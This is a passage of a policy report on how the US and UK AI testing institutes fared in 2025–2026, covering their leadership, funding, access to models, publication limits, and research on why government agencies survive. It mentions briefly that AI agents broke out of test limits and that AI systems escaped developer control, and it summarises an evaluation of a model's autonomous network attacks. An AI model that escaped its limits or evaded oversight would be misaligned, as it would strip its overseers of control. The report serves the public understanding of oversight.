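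The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the institute more work, including studying whether leading Chinese models repeated Communist Party talking points and publishing the results "as appropriate". The institute published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models that September and another of DeepSeek's V4 Pro in May 2026. In between, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* rated a model from Moonshot AI as the most capable Chinese model at its release, though behind the leading American ones. These reports supported the administration's case for American AI and made the institute useful to the government, even though the government disliked the institute's original name.

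### Two directors and three new agreements

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the institute, and dropped him within days. A department official told Mitchell that the department had decided to "move in a different direction" while Burns was still onboarding. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that officials had asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Transformer reported that he held the job for four days and also traced his removal to the White House.

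The official account gives no reason for the change of mind, and the department almost certainly knew about Burns's career when it picked him. The press account, in which the White House was unhappy with him although the department was content, explains the reversal better. Burns was out within a week of the 17 April meeting that had eased the administration's feud with Anthropic, so the improved relations did not extend to the company's former employees. This matters for recruitment because only a few companies build the most advanced models, and many of the people who understand them have worked at one.

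Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, took over. On 5 May he announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST said the institute had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit Lutnick's directives and the Action Plan. Developers often supplied models with their safeguards reduced or removed, testers from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed for testing in classified settings. Transformer reported that in May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about the new agreements. The agreements stayed in force, but outsiders lost one of the few official descriptions of them.

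### The order of 2 June

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. The order opens with a promise not to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", and the scheme it sets out is voluntary. The scheme deals mainly with hacking, the ability of the Mythos preview that had alarmed officials.

Under the scheme, agencies led by the National Security Agency (NSA) had 60 days to design classified tests of models' hacking abilities and set a threshold. A model above the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that designation after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). A developer that takes part gives the government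 early access to a covered model. Selected "trusted partners" then get access before the public, so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

A draft in May gave the government a head start of up to 90 days, some industry officials wanted 14, and Trump settled on up to 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed version added the commerce secretary to the officials whom the others must consult. The order also makes AI-enabled cyberattacks a priority for prosecutors, according to a law-firm briefing by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026).

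The order did not formally take anything from the institute, whose mandate covers only leading "unclassified evaluations". But it moved the most consequential judgement, which models are dangerous enough to need special handling, from a civilian measurement agency to an intelligence agency, the NSA. There are good reasons to involve the NSA, because it employs skilled hackers and knows what foreign intelligence services can already do. With that knowledge, it can learn much more from a score on a public hacking test. However, the government already had a small expert team in this field. Some officials thought the order gave a new group the work that the institute was already doing, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

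### The halt to publication

The same report, on 9 June, said that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told the institute to stop publishing its model evaluations while agencies put the order into effect. The Journal linked the instruction to growing concern that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The institute was to keep testing models and sharing its results within the government.

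Secrecy has some justification here, because a detailed account of where a model's safeguards fail could help an attacker. The UK institute withholds such details too. This justifies cutting sensitive passages from a report, but the institute's published evaluations consist mostly of scores and comparisons. Halting publication completely also removes the information that lets a hospital or a bank decide whether to use a model.

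Objections came from both parties. In a letter of 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to let the institute publish "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026). Budd supported a role for the NSA and wanted it to work with the institute. He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that the institute's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products.

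After that, the institute still released its GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July and, six days later, the Kimi K3 evaluation it had carried out with the UK institute. The testers put Kimi K3 in a simulated company network of about 20 machines and asked it to carry out a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models, and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone had given it a way in. They added that the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. This is useful public information, and the partnership with Britain evidently still worked.

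Both reports were about Chinese models. Findings about American models now reach the public mainly through the developers. According to Transformer, OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 each listed several weaknesses found by the UK institute and none found by the American one. The US institute may have found fewer, or it may not have been free to let the companies name them. One drawback of the halt is that outsiders can't tell which.

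The reports on Chinese models had also become narrower. On 13 August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick that the institute had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship, although the Action Plan had called for that work (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). The published summaries support his claim. The findings in NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) cover the model's abilities, safeguards and security, and the Kimi K3 evaluation covered only hacking. Khanna asked for the reasons by 1 September and asked whether the institute would test future Chinese models for propaganda.

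### No director and an unpublished framework

Khanna also complained that nobody was in charge. Fall had resigned on 20 July after three months. Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean at Purdue who had become NIST's director on 30 June, took over as the institute's acting head as well. A Commerce official told Axios that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary and that Raman had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. In April the department had announced Fall as "the next Director" without mentioning a time limit. Khanna's letter cited reports that the White House had forced Fall out, as it had Burns, but the published accounts of Fall's departure describe a resignation.

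The department expected to name a permanent successor within weeks. It had not done so by 8 November, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. Raman runs an agency with a budget of $1.85 billion, about 185 times the institute's yearly appropriation, so he can give the institute only a small part of his time. The evaluators can run their tests without a director, but they need someone senior enough to take a finding to the cabinet secretaries who decide, and to object when another agency takes over their work.

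Other agencies took on new roles that summer. In July the White House introduced "Gold Eagle", a clearinghouse that looks for cybersecurity weaknesses, coordinates security reviews and manages access to some advanced models. The institute was not listed as a participant, according to National CIO Review's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*.

At the start of August the White House said it had finished the voluntary framework that the June order required. The tests and thresholds were classified. The Next Web reported that officials also would not release the framework itself, although it was unclassified. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that staff from Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies went to Washington on 4 August to review a draft. Chris McGuire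 of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

The secrecy favours companies that officials already know. A large developer can learn roughly what the government will want in a meeting, while a small one has to guess. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview and that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted the text published. The text was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The June order at least produced written criteria, which officials had lacked when they restricted Anthropic's models ten days after Trump signed it. But only a small group of people can check whether officials follow them.

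### The Super Intelligence Force

In late September, after reports that AI systems had escaped their developers' control, Trump hosted the heads of the main AI companies at the White House. They signed a voluntary safety accord, and he asked them for "tremendous self-policing". The administration has not said how it will check whether the companies keep to the accord. The institute would have been an obvious choice to do the checking, since it already had testing agreements with several of them.

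On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the task force, which answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) listed three other members, namely the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the federal personnel office, and Emil Michael, who oversees the Pentagon's AI office. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) names Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members too. Neither list includes Lutnick or Raman. The task force is to consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure companies and AI developers, and none of its announced duties involves testing a model.

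The institute's latest name comes from Trump's order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" across the executive branch. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* describes the order. The institute's duties now refer to "SI systems" but are otherwise much as Lutnick set them in 2025.

A less public change may matter more. Two former officials told the Associated Press that White House officials had recently asked the institute's staff to report informally to a White House office. They did not say which office, and spoke anonymously to protect people still working at the institute. The White House did not answer specific questions about the request. Critics fear that political appointees could tone down the institute's findings to please the industry.

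Others argue that the institute would gain prominence, and perhaps money, from being close to the president. This argument has some merit, because the officials who decided to restrict Anthropic's models in June were in or near the White House and had little need of an office inside NIST. Staff who report to the White House might hear of such a decision early enough to test the model. Britain's experience offers some support. Transformer found that the UK institute had more influence across government and pointed to its staff's close links with Downing Street and the intelligence services.

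There is little sign of these benefits so far. The institute had the same $10 million in November as before the change. The White House could already intervene in the institute, as it did with Burns. The institute's problem was getting its findings to the White House, and an informal reporting line helps with that only if someone there wants to read them. The British arrangement was also public, because Jade Leung held an official post as the prime minister's adviser. Under an informal arrangement, staff may receive unrecorded instructions, and Congress would not know whom to question.

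### Money and staff

Some sources give the institute's yearly budget as $10 million and others as about $15 million. Both figures are right. Members of the U.S. House (2026) wrote to their colleagues on the appropriations committee that Congress had given it $10 million for fiscal 2026, out of $55 million for all of NIST's work on AI. It had received the same amount in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. It also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances federal IT projects, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026. IFP, a Washington think tank, therefore adds half the loan to the 2026 appropriation:

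10 + (10 ÷ 2) = $15 million.

The difference also explains why comparisons with Britain vary. ABC News put the UK institute's budget at eight times the US institute's, and Transformer put it at almost six times. Eight times $10 million is $80 million and six times $15 million is $90 million, both roughly consistent with the UK institute's £66 million.

| Yearly amount | What it represents |
|---|---|
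| $10 million | Congress's appropriation, fiscal 2024 to 2026 |
| About $15 million | The 2026 appropriation plus half the loan |
| $26 million | IFP's estimate for a limited institute |
| $27 million | The White House's request for fiscal 2027 |
| $84 million | IFP's estimate for doing everything in the Action Plan |

The loan provided funding until the end of September 2026. Unless new money has replaced it, the institute's budget is now a third smaller than it was in the summer. The White House's request for 2027 would more than make up for this, and includes $16 million for faster testing of new models, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress. But officials prepared the request before the Mythos preview, and IFP considers it too small given what has happened since. Kratsios agreed at a House hearing in July that the institute needed more resources, and said it struggled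 to recruit people who could earn far more in industry.

NIST has not published a current headcount. Transformer reported that the UK institute, which has over 100 technical staff, was more than three times as large, so the American figure is probably around 30. That is consistent with IFP's estimate that one technical employee costs about $350,000 a year in total. At that rate, $15 million would pay for at most 43 people, before any spending on computing or contractors. The team has strong people. Its head of AI safety in July was Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning models with human intentions. The Associated Press has mentioned departures since then but did not say who left or how many.

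### The institute on the five points

The institute's legal basis is as weak as it was in 2023, after three names and a change of government, though bills in Congress would write it into law. Its funding has barely changed since its first year, while the models it tests have become far more capable and it has been given more to do. Its leadership has weakened. One head was removed within days, another was gone within three months, and the acting director also has a larger agency to run.

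The institute's access to models has held up best. Two sources told Transformer in July that testing was continuing as it had under Biden, and in late November NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) still listed voluntary agreements with developers among its tasks. But NIST's count of more than 40 evaluations dates from May, before developers also had to deal with the NSA. Time before a release is limited, and if the NSA's tests decide whether a model is "covered", developers have less reason to make time for the institute's.

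The institute's publishing has declined most. In late November, its web page still showed the July assessment of GLM-5.2 as news, although Chinese and American companies had released several important models since. People outside the government now see too few of the institute's reports to judge it by them.

The institute's influence on decisions was never secure, since neither agencies nor developers have any legal duty to act on its findings. The best evidence that it still has influence is from June, when its testers and the NSA judged Anthropic's first proposed fixes inadequate and the company had to do more. Transformer also cited reports that the institute would play a "crucial" role in the White House's voluntary standards, but no published document describes that role. When the Associated Press asked about the institute in November, the White House replied with a statement about the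 Super Intelligence Force and a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his outside science advisers.

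## Why has the UK institute outlasted two prime ministers?

The UK AI Security Institute began as a more personal arrangement than its American counterpart, under an outside chair who reported to the prime minister. Britain has since changed prime minister twice, and ministers have renamed the institute and abolished the department it belonged to. The institute is now closer to Downing Street than it was under either of its earlier names. But it still has no statutory basis, and events in September 2026 showed how easily it could lose access to the newest American models.

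### From taskforce to institute

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million in initial funding. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to a Downing Street meeting that year between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of development was "surprising even to them". In June he appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor with stakes in AI companies, to chair the taskforce and report directly to him and the technology secretary. The taskforce then had hardly any staff and no published methods, and its authority came from Sunak's interest in the subject.

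The taskforce took about a year to become a more permanent body. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind promised Sunak early access to their models. Hogarth recruited researchers from companies and universities into government posts and organised them into teams by type of risk. In November 2023, at the Bletchley Park summit, Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. Hogarth stayed as chair, while Oliver Ilott, a civil servant, ran the institute as director. The government promised to maintain the institute's 2024–25 funding level for the rest of the decade, as long as the need continued. In May 2024 the institute published its first test results, on five models it did not name, and released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use.

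In Max Weber's terms, Sunak's team had prepared for the succession. By the time he lost office, the institute had a director, a payroll, published methods and imitators abroad. The OECD lists six countries that set up similar bodies after the UK did, starting with the United States.

The companies' promises were less reliable. In 2024 a House of Commons committee found that the institute had been unable to get some developers' models for testing before release (Rowe, *MPs on AI*). The MPs asked the next government to name the companies that had refused.

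### A new government and a new name

Labour won the election of July 2024 and could have dropped a project so closely linked to Sunak. Within weeks it shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that the Conservatives had announced, but it kept the institute and its leaders.

The bigger change came in February 2025, when the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. This followed a summit at which the US vice-president, JD Vance, had criticised AI safety efforts (MacKenzie, *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*). Kyle told MPs that the institute would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, rather than on free speech or deciding what counts as bias. He also announced closer ties with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre, and a criminal misuse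 team to work with the Home Office (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

Kyle said the new name only described what the team had always done. Critics disagreed. AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* treated the partnership with the defence laboratory as a turn towards military and intelligence uses of AI. The institute's later work mostly supports Kyle. It kept studying the risk that models might escape control, which his statement had kept in the remit, and it published a large study in *Science* of how chatbots persuade people, a subject that hardly fits a narrow list of security threats. The new name made the institute harder to attack in Washington, where Lutnick dropped "safety" from the American institute's name four months later.

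### The department disappears

Andy Burnham took over from Keir Starmer, a fellow Labour politician, in July 2026 and reorganised the government more drastically than Starmer had. On 22 July he announced that he would abolish the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Sunak had created three years earlier and which had housed the institute from the start. Science went to the business department, digital services to the culture department, and AI to the centre of government.

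Heloise Dunlop of the Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works, thought breaking up DSIT was a mistake. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, she argued that the department had just got over the disruption of being set up, and that the AI minister now had responsibilities in two departments instead of the backing of one united department. The reorganisation was harder on the Government Digital Service, which builds online services for the whole of government. The Stack quoted a former employee who said its staff had belonged to three departments in three years. The digital service is older and better known than the AI Security Institute, so neither reputation nor technical skill seems to have kept ministers from moving it.

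The institute's destination was a little unclear at first. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* put it in the Cabinet Office. Two days later, the government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* put it in the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which combines Downing Street with the core of the Cabinet Office. In October the AI Security Institute's website still described it as a directorate of the abolished department.

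The institute now sits in the same office as a new AI Taskforce, which has little in common with the 2023 taskforce beyond the word "taskforce". The former science minister Lord Vallance chairs the new taskforce and reports to Burnham. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, leads it and now attends Cabinet. It is meant to spread the use of AI through public services and help the economy grow. Narayan also speaks for the institute, so one minister is responsible for both promoting AI and testing it. The Pentagon's AI office has the same conflict, though in Britain separate teams at least do the two jobs.

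| From | Prime minister | Body and its home | Led by | Money and technical staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Sunak | Foundation Model Taskforce, science department | Ian Hogarth (chair) | £100 million at launch |
| November 2023 | Sunak, then Starmer | AI Safety Institute, science department | Hogarth; Oliver Ilott (director) | Yearly funding promised for the rest of the decade |
| February 2025 | Starmer | AI Security Institute, science department | Ilott, then Adam Beaumont (interim) | About £66 million a year; over 100 staff |
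| July 2026 | Burnham | AI Security Institute, Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet | Henry de Zoete, joined by Nate Burnikell | Over 100 staff; a share of a further £500 million |

The £100 million in the table was a single starting sum and the £66 million is a yearly budget, so the institute's funding has not fallen by a third.

### Jade Leung's two jobs

For just over a year, the link between the institute and Downing Street was largely one person, Jade Leung. She was already the institute's chief technology officer when Starmer made her his AI adviser in August 2025. She reported directly to him and to the technology secretary, and divided her time between Number 10 and the institute, according to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025).

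The arrangement gave the prime minister an adviser who knew what the tests could and could not measure. It also let the institute reach the prime minister without going through its department. But her second job went well beyond safety. When she stepped down, Narayan thanked her for helping to set up AI Growth Zones around the country and for securing an AI deal with Ukraine. An adviser with those duties has reasons to want AI companies to do well in Britain, even if those reasons never affect a test result.

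In September 2026 the Cabinet Office announced that Leung would leave both full-time jobs at the end of the month for personal reasons. She kept a role at the institute as its vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. The government said it would appoint a new prime ministerial adviser "in due course". Her departure would have weakened the institute's link to the prime minister if that link had depended only on her, but two months later the institute's directors wrote to the prime minister themselves.

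### The directors' letter

Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell sent Burnham a four-page letter on 29 November 2026. The next day Burnham read parts of it aloud to the Liaison Committee, the senior MPs who question the prime minister about his whole programme. His office published the letter that afternoon.

de Zoete and Burnikell told Burnham that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this was speeding up development. They could not tell how far it would go, or whether AI might eventually build better AI with no people involved. They believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI might advance faster than anyone's ability to oversee it. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be good enough for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*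 (2026).

The letter went from two named officials to the prime minister and then to the public in a little over a day, and no minister or personal adviser rewrote it. Frederick Lindemann's wartime staff seldom had the chance to be read unedited. Along with the letter, Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, with himself as chair, and asked the institute to publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

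The speed is also a reason to be cautious about how much the letter changed. Burnham had said in September that AI would be at the top of the agenda when Britain led the G20 in 2027. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the Saturday, the day before the letter was dated, and he told the MPs that he had taken a lot of advice. Most likely the directors were putting on record what they had already told him, so that he could quote it. The letter is still useful because written advice can be checked later, but it is weaker evidence of influence than one that changed his mind.

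Burnham also made the findings sound firmer than the passage he was quoting. After reading out the directors' description of AI improving itself, he added that the prospect had "come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times attributed those words to the letter, but the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, shows they were Burnham's own. Nobody misquoted a test result, but newspaper readers saw Burnham's confidence attributed to the institute. Burnham also chose to publish this letter and is not obliged to publish the next one.

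MPs have waited longer for responses. On 7 September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that it had asked to meet the institute in July and had waited almost two months for confirmation. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, asked the question that prompted Burnham to read from the letter.

### A law that ministers keep considering

Legal existence is the weakest of the institute's five points of durability. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie reminds the new prime minister that Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies" building the most powerful models. PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill* reported that Kyle had said Labour would put the voluntary codes for frontier AI into law. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's legislative strategy for AI right* described press reports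 of a bill that would also make the institute an arm's-length body, a public organisation that ministers fund but do not run from day to day.

That bill has not appeared. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government would give the institute statutory powers. The minister, Feryal Clark, replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). In an April 2026 answer, Narayan described the institute's role as building evidence to inform government decisions (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

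Ministers sounded more open to a law after several incidents that summer in which AI agents broke out of their test limits. In August Narayan defended voluntary testing but would not rule out legislation (eWeek, *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, 2026). A month later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked him whether voluntary commitments were still enough (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). In October he said, "We will legislate wherever necessary" (Narayan, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, 2026).

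The actual proposals are much smaller, and would not give the institute a legal basis or oblige a developer to hand over a model. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) offered to explore using an existing cybersecurity bill to improve the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. In November Burnham promised an amendment to the same bill, committing the government to review whether its own services should come under the new rules.

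There is a respectable argument for leaving the institute as it is, since developers cooperate partly because it cannot punish them. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described it as treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew louder. Arm's-length status would make the institute harder to close but would take it out of the prime minister's office, where the letter of 29 November had such a quick reception. Parliament could avoid that trade-off by leaving the institute where it is and writing its duties, its access to the prime minister and its right to publish into law. For now, Burnham or any successor could close it with an announcement like the one that ended its parent department.

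### Shut out in September

The institute has had good access to models for most of its life. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that it was one of only a handful of organisations given Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Then, on 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved American organisations without letting the institute test it first. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this had never happened before with an Anthropic model, and that similar American testers did get access. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that some in Britain feared only Washington would review the most advanced models.

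The reason became clearer later that month. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until the US government had examined them. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, a senior official explained, "Because they're American companies", and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That claim is hard to reconcile with the June releases, which the UK institute had helped to test.

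On 12 October Narayan announced that the institute would keep testing models before release. The government said this followed work with the developers and Washington. Stan (2026) reported in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* that Narayan had lobbied for it. Asked whether the deal would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

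The interruption in the institute's access lasted about six weeks and had nothing to do with British politics. A British law requiring companies to test models before selling them in Britain might not have prevented it, because Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 to British customers. The institute regained access because ministers were willing to make a diplomatic effort. It therefore needs political sponsors for its daily work as well as for its survival.

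### Staff, publication and influence

The institute has kept its staff and its money. Narayan still counted more than a hundred technical experts there in October, after the move and Leung's departure. The November Budget added £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. The government has not said how much of this will go to the institute.

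The institute has also kept publishing. In work featured on its site that autumn, it estimated that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models at hacking, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. A ministry could use this estimate to judge how long it has to strengthen its defences. The American institute now seldom releases such findings.

The clearest example of a test result leading to government action dates from April 2026. The institute had tested Anthropic's Mythos preview and found it "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model, according to Wiggin's *Government publishes open letter to businesses*. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and the security minister, Dan Jarvis, used the finding in *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), an open letter urging business leaders to prepare for a new kind of attack.

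### Which explanations hold up

Funding explains less of the institute's survival than it seems to. The American institute survived the change of government in January 2025 on about an eighth of the British budget, and Burnham abolished a department that had far more money than the British institute. Generous funding mostly shows that ministers already valued the work, though it did pay for a team large enough to finish tests before a release date.

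The quality of its staff also doesn't fully explain why the institute has lasted. 18F had capable engineers too, and Trump's officials dismissed them overnight. Good researchers probably matter more for getting access to models than for survival, because developers have little reason to give unreleased models to people who can't find anything wrong with them. Google DeepMind, for instance, has expanded its research agreement with the institute.

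A better explanation is that the institute is useful to the security services. Kyle rebuilt its public case around national security, and its interim director in early 2026, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Intelligence and police officials stay in post when governments change, and they would object to losing a team they rely on. But the American institute also served security agencies. In June 2026 Trump gave one of them, the NSA, responsibility for the institute's most important judgement, so a testing body that is useful to security agencies may end up working for them.

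The institute has so far had support across parties. Sunak, a Conservative, founded it and two Labour prime ministers kept it. Burnham told MPs that Sunak deserved credit for a "global asset". De Zoete, who now runs it under Labour, was Sunak's AI adviser in Downing Street. When the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised the institute in the Commons in September, he asked about the model Anthropic had withheld, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Reform UK has never been in government, so whether it would keep the institute is untested.

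The simplest explanation is that nobody with the power to close the institute has wanted to. No British equivalent of DOGE has tried to take it over. This explanation is hard to separate from cross-party support, and the evidence is thin because only the 2024 change of prime minister brought in a different party. Burnham's reorganisation is still informative, because he was willing to break up what Sunak had built but kept the institute.

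Sceptics can fairly reply that this makes survival a matter of luck in prime ministers. The institute has always had a sponsor at the top of government, first Sunak, then Starmer, with Leung advising him, and now Burnham and Narayan. Moving it into the prime minister's own office has made that sponsorship more valuable and more dangerous to lose. While it belonged to the science department, a hostile prime minister would have had to go through a secretary of state with a reason to defend it, a protection that USDS lacked inside the White House.

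## What predicts whether a government body survives?

With only a handful of AI testing bodies to compare, it is hard to tell good design from luck. Political scientists have collected the opening and closing dates of hundreds of American federal agencies and studied what the survivors had in common. Most of those agencies were larger than an AI testing team, and the main data end in 1997, but the data give a rough idea of the odds of survival.

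### Counting closures

In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), the political scientist Herbert Kaufman listed the agencies inside the executive departments in 1923 and checked which were still there in 1973. Only 27, about 15%, had gone, and he concluded that agencies were generally durable.

Kaufman compared lists of agencies from two dates, so his method missed many closures. An agency that opened in 1930 and closed in 1950, for example, was on neither list. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, traced 63 federal bodies that opened during Franklin Roosevelt's first term. More than half lasted 12 years or less, so they opened and closed between Kaufman's two dates.

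Lewis avoided this problem in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) by following 426 agencies that opened between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 had ended, which is 59%, although the article gives 62%. Lewis counted an agency as ended if the government abolished it with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. By that definition, the US Digital Service ended in January 2025, when it became the US DOGE Service. Both AI institutes would count as surviving, since neither has changed all three.

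The work of a closed government body usually continues elsewhere. When Congress closed the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it gave the remaining duties to a new board. Federal programmes also seem to outlast the agencies that run them. According to a speaker in a discussion transcribed by the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, a 2010 study by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell found that a programme had about a 1% chance of outright termination each year in its first ten years, and that about 15% of programmes ended within 20 years. The study also found that programmes become safer after a decade, which fits these figures, since a constant 1% annual rate would end about 18% of programmes in 20 years.

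### The hazard rate

Researchers measure these risks with a hazard rate, which is the probability that a body closes in a given year if it has lasted until then. If the rate *h* stays the same every year, the chance of lasting *n* years is

S(n) = (1 − h)ⁿ.

Suppose 100 new agencies each face a 5% risk of closing every year. About five would close in the first year, then 5% of the remaining 95 in the second, and so on. About 66 would be left after eight years, or two presidential terms, and about 36 after 20 years. If the risk were 10% a year, about 43 would be left after eight years and 12 after 20.

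In *Political Learning from Rare Events*, Carpenter and Lewis (2004) reanalysed Lewis's data, leaving out agencies meant to be temporary. They counted 227 closures over 6,216 agency-years, or about 3.7% a year. At that rate, an agency would have a 74% chance of lasting eight years.

Lewis estimated that an agency Congress created by statute was about half as likely to close in a given year as one the executive branch created on its own. He also estimated that the risk of closure rose by about 67% when a different party held the presidency than when the agency opened. The table applies that increase to the two illustrative rates, which could represent a body with a statute and a similar one without.

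| Yearly risk under a friendly president | Chance of lasting eight years | Chance if an opposing president serves four of them |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66% | 57% |
| 10% | 43% | 32% |

The risk also roughly doubled when one party held both Congress and the presidency, and about tripled when this coincided with an opposing president. 18F and USDS, which both opened under Obama, faced this combination in January 2017 and again in January 2025. They survived the first time, which is unsurprising, because tripling a 4% annual risk still leaves an 88% chance of surviving the year.

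Politics also predicts closures in Britain better than performance does. Between 1989 and 2012, ministers tended to close executive agencies that earlier ministers had created, while missing performance targets did not make an agency more likely to be closed.

### The dangerous years

The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1967 that the older a bureau is, the less likely it is to die. Carpenter and Lewis instead expected the risk of closure to start low, rise and then fall. In their model, politicians learn about an agency mainly from rare and visible failures. Closing it is expensive and hard to reverse, so they wait until the failures add up. An agency that survives this period has usually shown that it fails rarely enough to be worth keeping.

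The evidence that a body's risk of closure rises and then falls is stronger than the evidence for when it peaks. The peak is at about five years in a simple plot, but as late as 12 in some of the fitted models. The article's abstract gives the first figure and its conclusion gives the second. 18F closed shortly before it turned 11. The US and UK institutes will both turn five in November 2028, the month of the next US presidential election.

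Carpenter and Lewis also found that agencies were less likely to be closed when the government's deficit was larger. Closing an agency costs money at first, in severance pay, transfers and compensation for its supporters, though politicians often justify closures as savings. That gives some reason to look for another motive when they argue that a body has to close because money is short.

### Does good design keep an agency alive?

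Congress sometimes builds an agency to withstand presidents. In the 1930s Senator Harry Truman wanted the Interstate Commerce Commission, rather than a cabinet department, to regulate inland waterways, because "Transportation should be no political football". Lewis studied this kind of protection in his 2003 book *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design*. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, examined five kinds:

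- creation by statute;
- exclusion from the president's power to reorganise agencies;
- exemption from the White House budget office's review;
- fixed terms for the agency's leaders;
- limits on how many of its leaders may come from one party.

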